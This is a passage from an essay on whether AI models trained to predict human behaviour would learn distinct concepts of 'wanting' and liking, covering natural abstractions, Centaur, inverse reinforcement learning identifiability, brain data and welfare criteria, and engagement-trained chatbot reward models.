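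Wentworth's main evidence is that neural networks with different designs and training data often develop a simple internal signal for trees, sometimes a single neuron.

Wentworth and David Lorell have since worked out when one learner's variable will translate into another's. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) deals with latent variables, which a learner infers to explain what it observes. A latent variable is natural over two observations if you can work it out from either one alone and if, once you know it, neither observation helps you predict the other. The gear's speed qualifies because you can work it out from a patch on either side of the gear, and once you know it, the jiggling in one patch doesn't help you predict the jiggling in the other. Such a variable doesn't always exist, and in practice it usually meets the conditions only approximately.

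For the smoker, this standard seems to favor "wanting" over liking. How long she looks at the packet and how often she buys another are both evidence of how strong her cravings are. Her enjoyment shows briefly on her face and in what she tells her friends, but hardly at all in the shop's records. Many learners might therefore find a variable for "wanting", though a hedonist would care far more about liking.

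### What Wentworth claims about values

*Alignment By Default* gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. It compares values to the branching pattern of a tree, where the tree is a natural abstraction and the pattern is one of its properties.

Wentworth has since said that the post explained his view poorly. He endorses the claim that the *things people value* are natural abstractions, and he later put its probability at 85% or more. For example, if a father values his daughter's health, other learners would probably have concepts of both the daughter and her health. Wentworth is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. His main reason for doubt is how much values differ between distant cultures.

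The claim he endorses would do little to help an AI find welfare. If it is true, a model of the smoker would have concepts of cigarettes, lungs, money and friends, which are the things her desires are about. But the model might have no variable for how much she wants each of them, how much she enjoys them, or how well her life is going.

A concept can also be useful for studying people even if not every mind would discover it. Anyone trying to predict when a football referee will blow the whistle would need the concept of offside, which nobody would arrive at by studying physics. Welfare might be like this, although people's behavior depends much less directly on their welfare than the whistle does on the offside rule.

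### Objections to convergence

One well-known argument for convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that larger neural networks seem to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learned from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise with network size, whether or not the networks agree more. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data.

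Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items were close neighbors, but not about how far apart the neighbors were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that vision and language models agree much less about a fixed number of an item's nearest neighbors, such as ten, when researchers test them on a larger set of items. The agreement stays stable if the number of neighbors grows along with the set, so the models seem to agree more about an item's rough neighborhood than about its exact neighbors.

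Two models that roughly match on which concepts are close together might not both separate "wanting" from liking. Both could place craving near temptation and enjoyment near delight, but one might place craving far from enjoyment while the other represents them as nearly the same.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often converge on similar abstractions, but compares this to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because both are vertebrates that need to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Learners may likewise converge only when they have similar data, goals and designs.

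The essay's best example comes from programs that classify images. Earlier programs' concepts matched human ones only in typical cases. They labeled ordinary photographs of apples correctly, but a change people barely notice could make them label an apple a toaster. Researchers led by Stanislav Fort trained networks to classify each image consistently at several resolutions. These networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur colored it green and added spikes.

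A model's concept of enjoyment could match ours in the same limited way. It might work well for people who eat dessert because they like it, but fail for a smoker who craves something she barely enjoys. Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to almost every learner. These shared pressures are a good reason to expect learners to agree about gears and apples, but a weaker reason to expect agreement when only unusual cases reveal the difference between two concepts.

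*An Ontology of Representations* objects that AI systems converge on the statistics of the world as people have measured and described it, rather than on the world's own divisions. This is less of a problem for a model of people, since their descriptions are part of what it has to predict. But those descriptions can blur the distinction between wanting something and enjoying it, which matters for welfare. Someone who says "I'd like a cigarette" is reporting that she wants one, not that she will enjoy it.

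### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts. People absorb them from their culture much as a language model absorbs patterns from the text it is trained to predict. Children hear adults call some acts fair and others selfish, form concepts of fairness and selfishness, and learn to find it rewarding to act on the approved ones. In Millidge's view, these concepts are only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger, which helps explain why people often act against their own values. He describes the account as speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

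If Millidge is right, language models should learn about human values fairly easily, because they learn from the same sort of material that people do. He thinks they already have a sophisticated knowledge of these values. A model would then understand the smoker's considered desire to quit and the ideas about health and self-control behind it. It would know about her craving, and how little pleasure she gets from smoking, only to the extent that people write about such things. It might therefore explain very well why smokers want to quit but judge poorly whether this smoker enjoyed her last cigarette.

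Millidge also thinks that values don't form a coherent system, any more than the concept of a chair has a precise definition. A model could represent them accurately without finding a natural kind, just as it could represent culinary vegetables. It would also learn a culture's mistakes. If everyone who wrote about smoking admired it, the model would learn that smoking is part of a good life.

Training a model on silent video and shop records, with no text, could test Millidge's view. If human values are a natural abstraction in people's behavior, the model should form some version of them. If Millidge is right, it should learn a lot about what people do and very little about what they think they ought to do.

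### When prediction requires two variables

If people always enjoyed things exactly as much as they pursued them, a model could use one number to predict both what someone would buy and how happily she would describe it. A second number wouldn't improve its predictions, even if the brain had separate mechanisms for pursuit and enjoyment.

A second variable helps only if "wanting" and liking sometimes diverge in the data and each affects something the model must predict. The second condition explains why a model that predicts only cigarette sales can ignore liking.

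| Data | What a second variable could help to predict |
|---|---|
| Purchases alone | Usually nothing |
| Meals, with ratings from hungry and full people | How good a last bite tastes to someone who wants no more |
| Purchases and diaries of people with addictions | Heavy use together with little reported pleasure |
| Trials of dopamine blockers | Less effort for a drink that people rate as highly as before |
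| Reports of regret | Which purchases people will wish they hadn't made |
| Brain recordings | Activity that follows pleasure when effort doesn't |

Not all of these would lead a model to the same variable. If appetite and pleasure fade together during a meal, the model needs only a variable for how full the person is. Predicting regret may require a variable for considered desire, since people can regret a cigarette they enjoyed. Brain recordings help only if they are detailed enough to pick up the relevant activity, and the best-studied pleasure hotspot in rats is about a cubic millimeter.

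Even when a second variable helps, the benefit may be small. Researchers usually score these models by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is 0 if the model was certain of what happened and grows as the probability it gave to that outcome falls. Suppose 95% of the people who regularly buy something enjoy it, and 5% don't. A model that tracks only pursuit can do no better than give every buyer a 95% chance of reporting enjoyment. Its average penalty for each report would be

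−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A model that also tracked liking perfectly would have a penalty of 0, so the second variable could reduce the penalty by at most 0.20 per report. If only one prediction in a hundred is about enjoyment, the reduction averages at most 0.002 per prediction. A small model would probably predict better by using its capacity for something else. A large model with enough data might well learn the difference, since large language models learn many facts that come up less often than this.

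Text is more promising than purchases because people write a great deal about craving things they no longer enjoy, so a language model probably represents "wanting" without enjoyment. To check, researchers could train one probe for craving and another for enjoyment on stories in which the two go together, then apply both to a story about a smoker who craves a cigarette but doesn't enjoy it. If the probes show high craving and low enjoyment, the model represents them separately.

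To find out whether the model uses these variables, the researchers would have to change one and see how that affected the story. Lowering the enjoyment variable should make the character complain about the taste but still reach for the packet. Even if it did, the model might have learned only how people talk about craving. Novelists described unhappy addicts long before anyone measured dopamine, and a model could learn to do the same without representing anything like the process that Berridge found in rats.

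### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

A model might predict people extremely well and still miss the mechanism behind their behavior. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this possibility using planetary motion, where scientists already know the mechanism. They simulated planets moving around their suns and trained a neural network on 10 million sequences of positions. In new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

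They then gave the network some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had been relying on something like this law should have learned the task quickly. Instead, its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system.

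The researchers also trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the planets' actual masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

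Their experiments with the board game Othello are closer to the smoker's case. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In other tests, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model trained on purchases might similarly treat two smokers alike if both buy a pack a day, even though only one enjoys smoking.

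The results also suggest why training on more kinds of data would help. If the Othello networks had needed to predict the score as well as the next move, they would have had to represent the differences between boards that affect the score. Similarly, a model that has to predict smokers' diaries as well as their purchases would have to represent the differences between smokers that affect what they write.

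These failures don't show that a model would miss every hidden mechanism. In a simpler task, networks predicted the moves of an agent along a line of two to five positions, and they behaved much more as if they tracked its position when the line had fewer positions. A division between two variables may be easier to find than the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues also cite an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. Designers could likewise give a model of people separate variables for "wanting" and liking. That might make the model more useful, but the model would not have discovered the separation itself.

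### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the most prominent attempt to predict human choices in general. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. During training, they scored only the model's predictions of people's responses, not its predictions of the instructions those people had read.

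The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the average penalty per response, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A new task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
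| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A model would get Centaur's penalty of 0.44 if it always gave a 64% chance to the choice that the person went on to make, and Llama's 0.58 if it always gave 56%. Centaur's advantage over Llama in familiar experiments, 0.14, is about 70 times the 0.002 that a variable for liking would reduce the penalty by in the earlier example. A developer who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice whether Centaur had such a variable.

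Centaur's training probably did little to encourage a representation of welfare. The experiments mostly concern decision-making, memory, learning and planning, and Centaur learned to predict people's responses in those tasks, not how much they enjoyed a reward.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity had become more useful than Llama's for predicting brain scans of 94 people making a series of choices, although neither model had trained on brain data. Centaur therefore holds some information related to what happens in the brain during a choice. But many things vary during such a task, including attention, surprise and the options on the screen, so better predictions don't show that Centaur represents "wanting" or any other particular process.

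Several critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks like a person and one that doesn't could produce the same answers, so matching answers can't show how Centaur works. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, reports more specific complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond faster than any person could. These complaints are better evidence against Centaur than the general argument, because human limits are clues to how human memory and perception work.

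In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with "Please choose option A". A person would choose A, but Centaur still tended to give the answers that people had given to the original tasks. It may therefore have learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the question. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, that Centaur still did best with its full instructions, and that they didn't address its success on new experiments. Their result is a good reason to distrust Centaur's explanations of behavior, but it doesn't show that all of its accuracy comes from memorized patterns.

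A model can also predict choices well without being able to behave like a person on its own. If someone has chosen the left-hand option twenty times in a row, her next choice is easy to predict. Simulating a whole session, in which each choice depends on the simulated ones before it, is harder. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur both ways on three tasks and found that it predicted well but generated behavior that differed systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike results from their own simulations, so Centaur's success at simulation may depend on the task.

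The best evidence that Centaur has captured something general about people comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026). AI agents developed theories of how people choose between options, using 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories based on simulated data can carry over to humans. Memorized patterns alone probably wouldn't make this possible. But the agents built the theories from Centaur's choices, so the result doesn't show that Centaur uses anything like those theories internally.

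*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained on the same experiments as Centaur. The smallest has 135 million parameters, while Centaur has 70 billion. Researchers could compare models of different sizes to test whether a variable for liking appears only above a certain size, but they would need data that such a variable helps predict.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts what a person will do in one experiment from what she did in another. In one comparison, its average penalty was 0.11 lower than Centaur's. To do well, it has to extract traits that carry over between tasks, such as impatience or a taste for risk. Predicting across tasks is a more promising way to find "wanting" than predicting the next choice in a single task, because a sensitized dopamine system should affect how someone responds to many cues.

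Training a model to predict brain activity could help it represent liking. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes models that predict brain activity across a variety of experiments and everyday situations, and suggests that future simulators could generate behavior and brain activity together. Representing pleasure would help such a simulator predict brain activity even when the pleasure had no effect on a person's choices. But the simulator could still predict most of the brain's activity from what the person was seeing and doing, and give pleasure very little weight.

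### A test with dopamine agonists

Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists would provide a much better test than average accuracy. Some of them develop new urges to gamble, shop or binge, and if Berridge is right, their "wanting" rises without a matching rise in liking. Researchers could find out whether a model trained on ordinary behavior had learned anything that would help it understand these patients:

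1. Train the model on the daily lives of people who have no addiction and take no dopamine drugs. The data should include what they do and how much they enjoy it.
2. Give the model complete records from a few patients whose gambling increased after they started the drug.
3. Ask it to predict how much other patients, whose *shopping* has increased, enjoy what they buy.

The model is deliberately given few examples because, as in the experiment with planets, the test is how it extends a little new information. If it already has separate variables for "wanting" and liking, it needs to learn only that the drug raises one of them, and can then apply this to shopping. A model with a single variable would probably predict that people who shop more also enjoy it more. It could learn that gambling while on this drug is an exception, but it would have no basis for predicting that shopping is one too.

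If Rolls is right that people normally want what they like, ordinary behavior may not contain enough exceptions for a model to learn to represent wanting and liking separately. Researchers could then add data in stages, starting with meals eaten when hungry and when full, then diaries about regret, then records from smokers, and test after each addition whether the model distinguishes the two. They would learn which kinds of experience the data must cover, which they couldn't determine from a single failure.

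The researchers would also have to measure how much the patients enjoy gambling and shopping, because the existing comparison covers only their liking for the medication. If the patients turned out to enjoy shopping much more than before, the single-variable model would be right about them. A language model's training data probably includes reports that these drugs can cause compulsive gambling, so the model could repeat this without inferring it. The researchers would have to remove such reports from the training data, or at least hide the name of the drug and the diagnosis.

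Finally, the test needs a comparison group of people who shop more for ordinary reasons, such as a pay rise or a new hobby, and who also enjoy it more. The model should predict higher enjoyment for them and roughly unchanged enjoyment for the patients. Without this group, a model could pass by predicting that nobody's enjoyment changes.

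## What behavior and brain data can identify

A system that acts on someone's behalf needs not only accurate predictions of what she will do but also a score for how much each outcome matters to her, so that it can choose between outcomes. One well-known way to get such a score is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

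Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw that many reward functions can usually fit the same behavior, and suggested picking the one that makes the observed behavior look best compared with the alternatives. Nothing guarantees that this is the person's own reward function.

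Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert driver can use any reward function that produces good driving. Someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the right one, so she has to ask which parts of it are identifiable, meaning that enough data of a given type would determine them.

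### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

A reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits anything a person does, because it makes every action optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this as an extreme case, but more plausible reward functions can also fit the same behavior.

If a person always took her best option, her choices would reveal which option that was, but not how much better it was than the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves something similar for a person who is still learning and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero. An observer can infer which action she prefers in each situation, but can infer nothing general about how she ranks the other actions.

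Researchers therefore usually assume that people slip, and that they slip more often when two options are close in value. The standard version of this is the logistic choice rule:

P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the value of taking something minus the value of leaving it. If d is 0, she takes it half the time. If she takes it 80% of the time, d must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The unit is arbitrary, since a person with less noise in her decisions and a smaller difference in value would make the same choices.

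The number covers everything a choice leads to, which creates another ambiguity. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an example. Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu, but a program might conclude that she finds the shot itself rewarding. Suppose she gets the shot 80% of the time, and a later reward counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one. The shot itself could be worth 1.39 to her, or it could be worth −0.41, because it hurts, and lead to protection worth 2, since −0.41 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.39.

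Cao and colleagues worked out how large this ambiguity is for people who follow the logistic rule. Whatever value you assign to each situation a person can be in, exactly one reward function fits both those values and her behavior:

reward = λ ln P(action) + V(now) − γV(next)

In this formula, λ (lambda) measures how noisy her choices are, and V(next) is the average value of the situations the action may lead to. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so her behavior supplies only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free.

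*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a fixed environment this remaining ambiguity consists of potential-based shaping, as in the simulated bicycle example, and the rewards for anything the person never does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists met the same problem in the 1990s when estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices.

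Watching the same person in a different environment removes most of the ambiguity. After learning that this year's vaccine didn't work, Miriam would still get it 80% of the time if she valued the shot for itself, but only 40% of the time if she wanted the protection. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to several people in different environments. But they must all have the same reward function, which is a safer assumption about experts at one task than about people deciding what to eat.

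The same behavior can also result from different combinations of desires and beliefs. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who already knows the reward can sometimes work out the beliefs. For instance, she can assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, and infer what the player expects from each type of serve. But in most of life, she knows neither the reward nor the beliefs.

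### A snack with and without a cue

Bias can be just as hard to detect. In an example from *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased person in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a rescaled version of that environment, so an observer has to intervene to tell them apart.

The following example shows how far intervention can go. A woman takes a snack from the office kitchen on 80% of the afternoons when a poster advertising it is on the wall, so the difference in value is 1.39. Here are three accounts of why, with enjoyment measured relative to going without:

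- Account A: she enjoys the snack by 1.39, and the poster has no effect.
- Account B: her enjoyment is −0.5, and the poster adds 1.89 of "wanting".
- Account C: the poster makes the snack more enjoyable, raising her enjoyment from −0.5 to 1.39.

| Account | Takes it with the poster | Takes it without the poster | Enjoyment with the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| B | 80% | 38% | −0.5 |
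| C | 80% | 38% | 1.39 |

Her choices can't distinguish the three accounts while the poster is up. Her choices after it is taken down can rule out either A or the other two. Twenty afternoons without the poster would usually be enough, since she should take about 16 snacks if A is right and about 8 if it isn't.

B and C predict the same rate of snack-taking, so the observer can't separate them by watching her for longer. He has to measure how much she likes the snack while the poster is up, using a measure that doesn't also pick up "wanting". This is hard because people's ratings of the two tend to match closely. The measure also has to be fairly precise, because B and C are the ends of a range. The poster could add 1 to her enjoyment and 0.89 to her "wanting", or any other combination that sums to 1.89.

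Suppose the observer does all this and finds that B is right. He now knows that the snack gives her slightly less pleasure than going without, and that she often takes it because of the poster. But his measurements don't settle whether pleasure is what matters for her welfare.

### Separating goals from irrationality

All three accounts assume that the woman tends to choose whatever has the most pull or value for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

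It turns out that any reward function at all will fit, if you pair it with the right planner. Some of the pairs are absurd:

- She has no goals, and just does what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational. She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Observing behavior in more environments doesn't help here, though it did with Miriam, because reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged in every environment. If we reverse account B, the woman's enjoyment of the snack is 0.5, the poster lowers its appeal to her by 1.89, and she tends to choose whatever appeals to her less. She still takes the snack 80% of the time with the poster and 38% without it.

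A scientist would normally dismiss such explanations as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that they aren't complicated, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces them. Given a program for the woman's behavior, each absurd pair takes only another line or two of code, and reversing a sensible pair takes little more than a couple of minus signs.

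They think a sensible pair, by contrast, needs a lot of extra detail about what counts as a bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to treat this effect as a bias and specify its strength for chocolate and for wine.

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. The paper relates this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. It also cites a proof that, without such assumptions, whatever an AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

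The claim that sensible explanations are longer is only a conjecture, and there is a good argument against it. Human behavior is very complicated, so a sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest one. The shortest program that behaves like a person may well contain something like desires and biases. Physics has the same problem in principle, because a "law" that lists everything that happens would fit all the data, but few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

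This reply deals fairly well with the idea that the woman has no goals. It does little to rule out the reversed explanations, because a program that minimizes a quantity is about as short as one that maximizes it. The observer could exclude them by assuming that people usually pursue what they value. Hardly anyone would object, but he would still be bringing his own assumption about her goals.

Getting the sign wrong also matters more for satisfying people's preferences than for predicting their behavior. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes these two purposes for attributing preferences to people. A forecaster could use the reversed version of account B and predict just as well, but an assistant that tried to satisfy the reversed preferences would do the opposite of what the woman wants.

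Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that the result doesn't rule out knowing what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a program needs only a few labeled examples of biases and preferences to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and it can learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, a few examples aren't enough to separate biases from preferences because the brain uses the same machinery for both, as when a moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

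Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. That would help with the smoker, who doesn't approve of her smoking, but somebody would still have to decide that her approval is the better guide.

Byrnes asked in the same discussion whether a perfect model of the brain would help. It surely would in part, because researchers who could see how the woman's brain produced her choices could check whether it compares options at all and whether the poster changes her enjoyment. But they would still need a way to tell which brain circuits are goals and which are biases.

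### When brain data can separate two theories

In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes brain signals from the quantities in a model of how someone decides, such as value and prediction error, and distinguishes both from the welfare criterion. The signals are noisy evidence about the quantities, and an evaluator then applies the criterion.

Zhu proves (Proposition 1) that brain data can separate two models that predict the same choices if and only if the models imply different distributions, given those choices, of the quantities that the brain signals encode. The probability of observing certain choices and signals together is the probability of the choices multiplied by the probability of the signals given the choices. Both models give the choices the same probability, so any difference must come from the signals. Zhu assumes that measurement noise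 blurs the signals in the same way for both models and can't make two different distributions identical.

Recording the woman's dopamine neurons could distinguish account B from account C, which her choices can't do. Suppose that these neurons signal prediction errors about enjoyment, and that someone hands her an unexpected snack while the poster is up. If B is right, the error is −0.5 and the neurons should fire less than usual. If C is right, the error is +1.39 and they should fire more.

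But Berridge's work suggests that the neurons might instead respond to the snack's total pull. The total is 1.39 on both accounts, so in that case researchers couldn't use the recording to tell the accounts apart, however many snacks she received. They therefore have to know what a signal encodes before they can use it, and much of their disagreement about dopamine is over what it encodes. Recordings from the hedonic hotspots would be a better choice.

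They also need to know how the signal's size relates to the quantity. If they know only that the signal rises with enjoyment, they could tell B from C by checking whether the poster raises the signal. But they couldn't tell C from a mixture in which the poster adds 1 to enjoyment and 0.89 to "wanting", because the signal rises in both cases. To tell those two apart, they would need equal steps in the signal to correspond to equal steps in enjoyment.

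Zhu adds that researchers must decide in advance what kinds of relationship between signal and quantity they will accept, and must compare the models in the same environment. Otherwise a defender of either model could keep adjusting the relationship until it fit.

The proposition shows what brain data could reveal in principle, not whether today's scanners are precise enough to reveal it. If choices already reveal how large a bias is, a scan wouldn't help a government set a tax to correct it.

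### Whether data can select a welfare criterion

Suppose the office manager wants to know whether taking down the poster would be good for the woman. Over 100 afternoons, removing it would reduce her snacks from 80 to about 38. The table shows how her total score would change under three criteria, each in its own units. The health criterion counts every snack as −1.

| Welfare criterion | If account B is right | If account C is right |
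|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | +21 | −130 |
| Strength of the pull she acts on | −130 | −130 |
| Health | +42 | +42 |

If B is right, for example, her total enjoyment rises by 21, from −40 (80 snacks at −0.5 each) to −19 (38 snacks at −0.5 each). If C is right, it falls from 111 (80 snacks at 1.39 each) to −19.

Brain data could help the manager choose between the columns, but Zhu states in Remark 1 that no brain or behavioral data can show which row is correct. The criterion appears only in the formula that scores the results. That formula plays no part in producing the woman's choices or brain signals, so the data are equally likely whichever criterion is correct. If two criteria we take seriously give different results for the poster, measurement can't settle whether taking it down helps her.

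A hedonist would object that the criterion does help produce the data, because welfare is pleasure, and pleasure affects the woman's facial expressions, what she learns and which neurons fire. A desire theorist can make the same objection, since desires affect choices. Even in Zhu's model, the long-run preferences that an evaluator may adopt as the criterion help produce behavior. So the claim that welfare leaves no trace in the data assumes that hedonism and most desire theories are false.

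A hedonist believes that the woman gets a certain amount of pleasure and that this amount is how well her life is going. Brain data can help measure the amount. But a perfectionist can accept every measurement, and predict the same smiles, choices and neural activity, while denying that pleasure is welfare. The predictions match because, even if pleasure is welfare, that fact has no effects beyond those of the pleasure itself. If you start out thinking each view is 50% likely, and both make the data equally probable, Bayes's rule leaves you at 50% however many scans you run.

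The hedonist might answer that people do sometimes discover what a thing is. Chemists found out that water is H₂O, and nobody thinks they merely chose a criterion for water. Boyd's moral realism suggests how people might discover what welfare is. Researchers could find out which property has been guiding people's judgments about what is good for them, and identify welfare with it. If the judgments followed liking closely and "wanting" hardly at all, that would support hedonism.

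This seems to be the best way to resist Zhu's remark, and it would make brain data relevant to the choice of a criterion. But it works only if whatever guides our judgments about welfare is in fact welfare. The perfectionist can say that people have been attending to the wrong thing, perhaps because pleasure is easier to notice than the slow loss of an ability, and brain scans can't show that she is wrong. So a weaker form of the remark holds, since we can't use data to select a criterion without a premise that connects the data to what is good for people.

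Data can also show that a criterion has nothing to apply to. If an evaluator proposes to satisfy the woman's stable preferences about snacks, but the data show that her preferences reverse whenever someone puts up a poster, he needs another criterion.

### Rational addiction or cue-triggered mistakes?

Economists have disagreed about addiction in much the same way. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which a smoker weighs the benefits of smoking against its later harms and follows the plan that best satisfies her stable preferences. If they are right, her smoking isn't a mistake, even if it eventually kills her.

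In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that drug use by addicts is frequently a mistake. They also assume that experience sensitizes people to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it.

Bernheim and Rangel's theory resembles account B. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), an earlier draft, states that cues change how the brain frames a decision but not the underlying preferences. Becker and Murphy's theory is closer to account A. If smokers were found to smoke less without cues around, its defenders could adopt something like account C, in which cues make smoking more enjoyable and smoking more is a sensible response.

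Zhu applies the framework to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which uses date of birth to decide who may ever legally buy tobacco. The government argued that over 80% of smokers start before age 20 and that addiction takes away their choices. This argument fits Bernheim and Rangel's theory much better than Becker and Murphy's.

But according to Zhu, the behavioral evidence on how teenagers start smoking fits both theories, because either could produce the same pattern of starting, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to stop. The theories imply different prediction errors, so brain data could separate them in principle. Existing studies of adolescents can't do this because they don't compare the theories in a common environment or specify in advance how brain signals relate to prediction errors.

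Brain data may not be the best next step, though. Taking down the poster was a simple test of account A, and changing how often smokers encounter cues would test the original theory of rational addiction in the same way. Researchers could also see whether smokers would pay to keep cigarettes out of reach. Becker and Murphy's smoker has no reason to, because she expects to carry out her plan anyway, but someone who knows that cues lead her into mistakes does. The results could also provide indirect evidence about liking, since a smoker who enjoyed cigarettes more around cues would be less eager to pay for this. But that evidence would depend on how well she predicts her own enjoyment.

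The government's impact assessment adopted health as its welfare criterion and used no brain measurements. It valued each year of life in good health at £70,000 and projected 154,800 fewer deaths in England by 2100. By that criterion, less smoking is better whichever theory is right, just as taking down the poster scored +42 in both columns. The dispute between the theories matters more for whether the law protects future smokers from mistakes or overrides an informed choice they would have made.

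Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011) that economists should keep brain data out of such arguments. They say economic models are about choices, not the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because their theories have content that no set of choices could reveal.

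Gul and Pesendorfer's objection works if Becker and Murphy claim only to describe how much people smoke, but it fails against Bernheim and Rangel's claim that smoking is often a mistake. That claim is about how the choice came about, so brain data are an obvious place to look for evidence of it.

Gul and Pesendorfer have a stronger case on welfare. Economists who follow them define welfare in terms of what people choose, and brain scans can't refute a definition. But this definition alone can't justify a policy. When an economist uses it to say that a smoker is better off with a cigarette, the claim means only that she chose to smoke it.

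## Learning a reward model from behavior

An economist can equate welfare with choice and leave it at that. Developers of apps and chatbots often build the same equation into a product, because they need a score that a computer can maximize. They usually go through four steps:

1. They record what people do or how people rate things.
2. They fit a reward model, which learns to give high scores to whatever people chose or rated highly.
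3. They train or steer a system to earn high scores.
4. People use the system and change their habits, and their new behavior becomes data for the next reward model.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model that Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, trained on user behavior. Software automatically labeled conversations according to how users interacted with the chatbot, and the reward model learned from the labels. The chatbot then discarded draft replies that scored poorly. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The company planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

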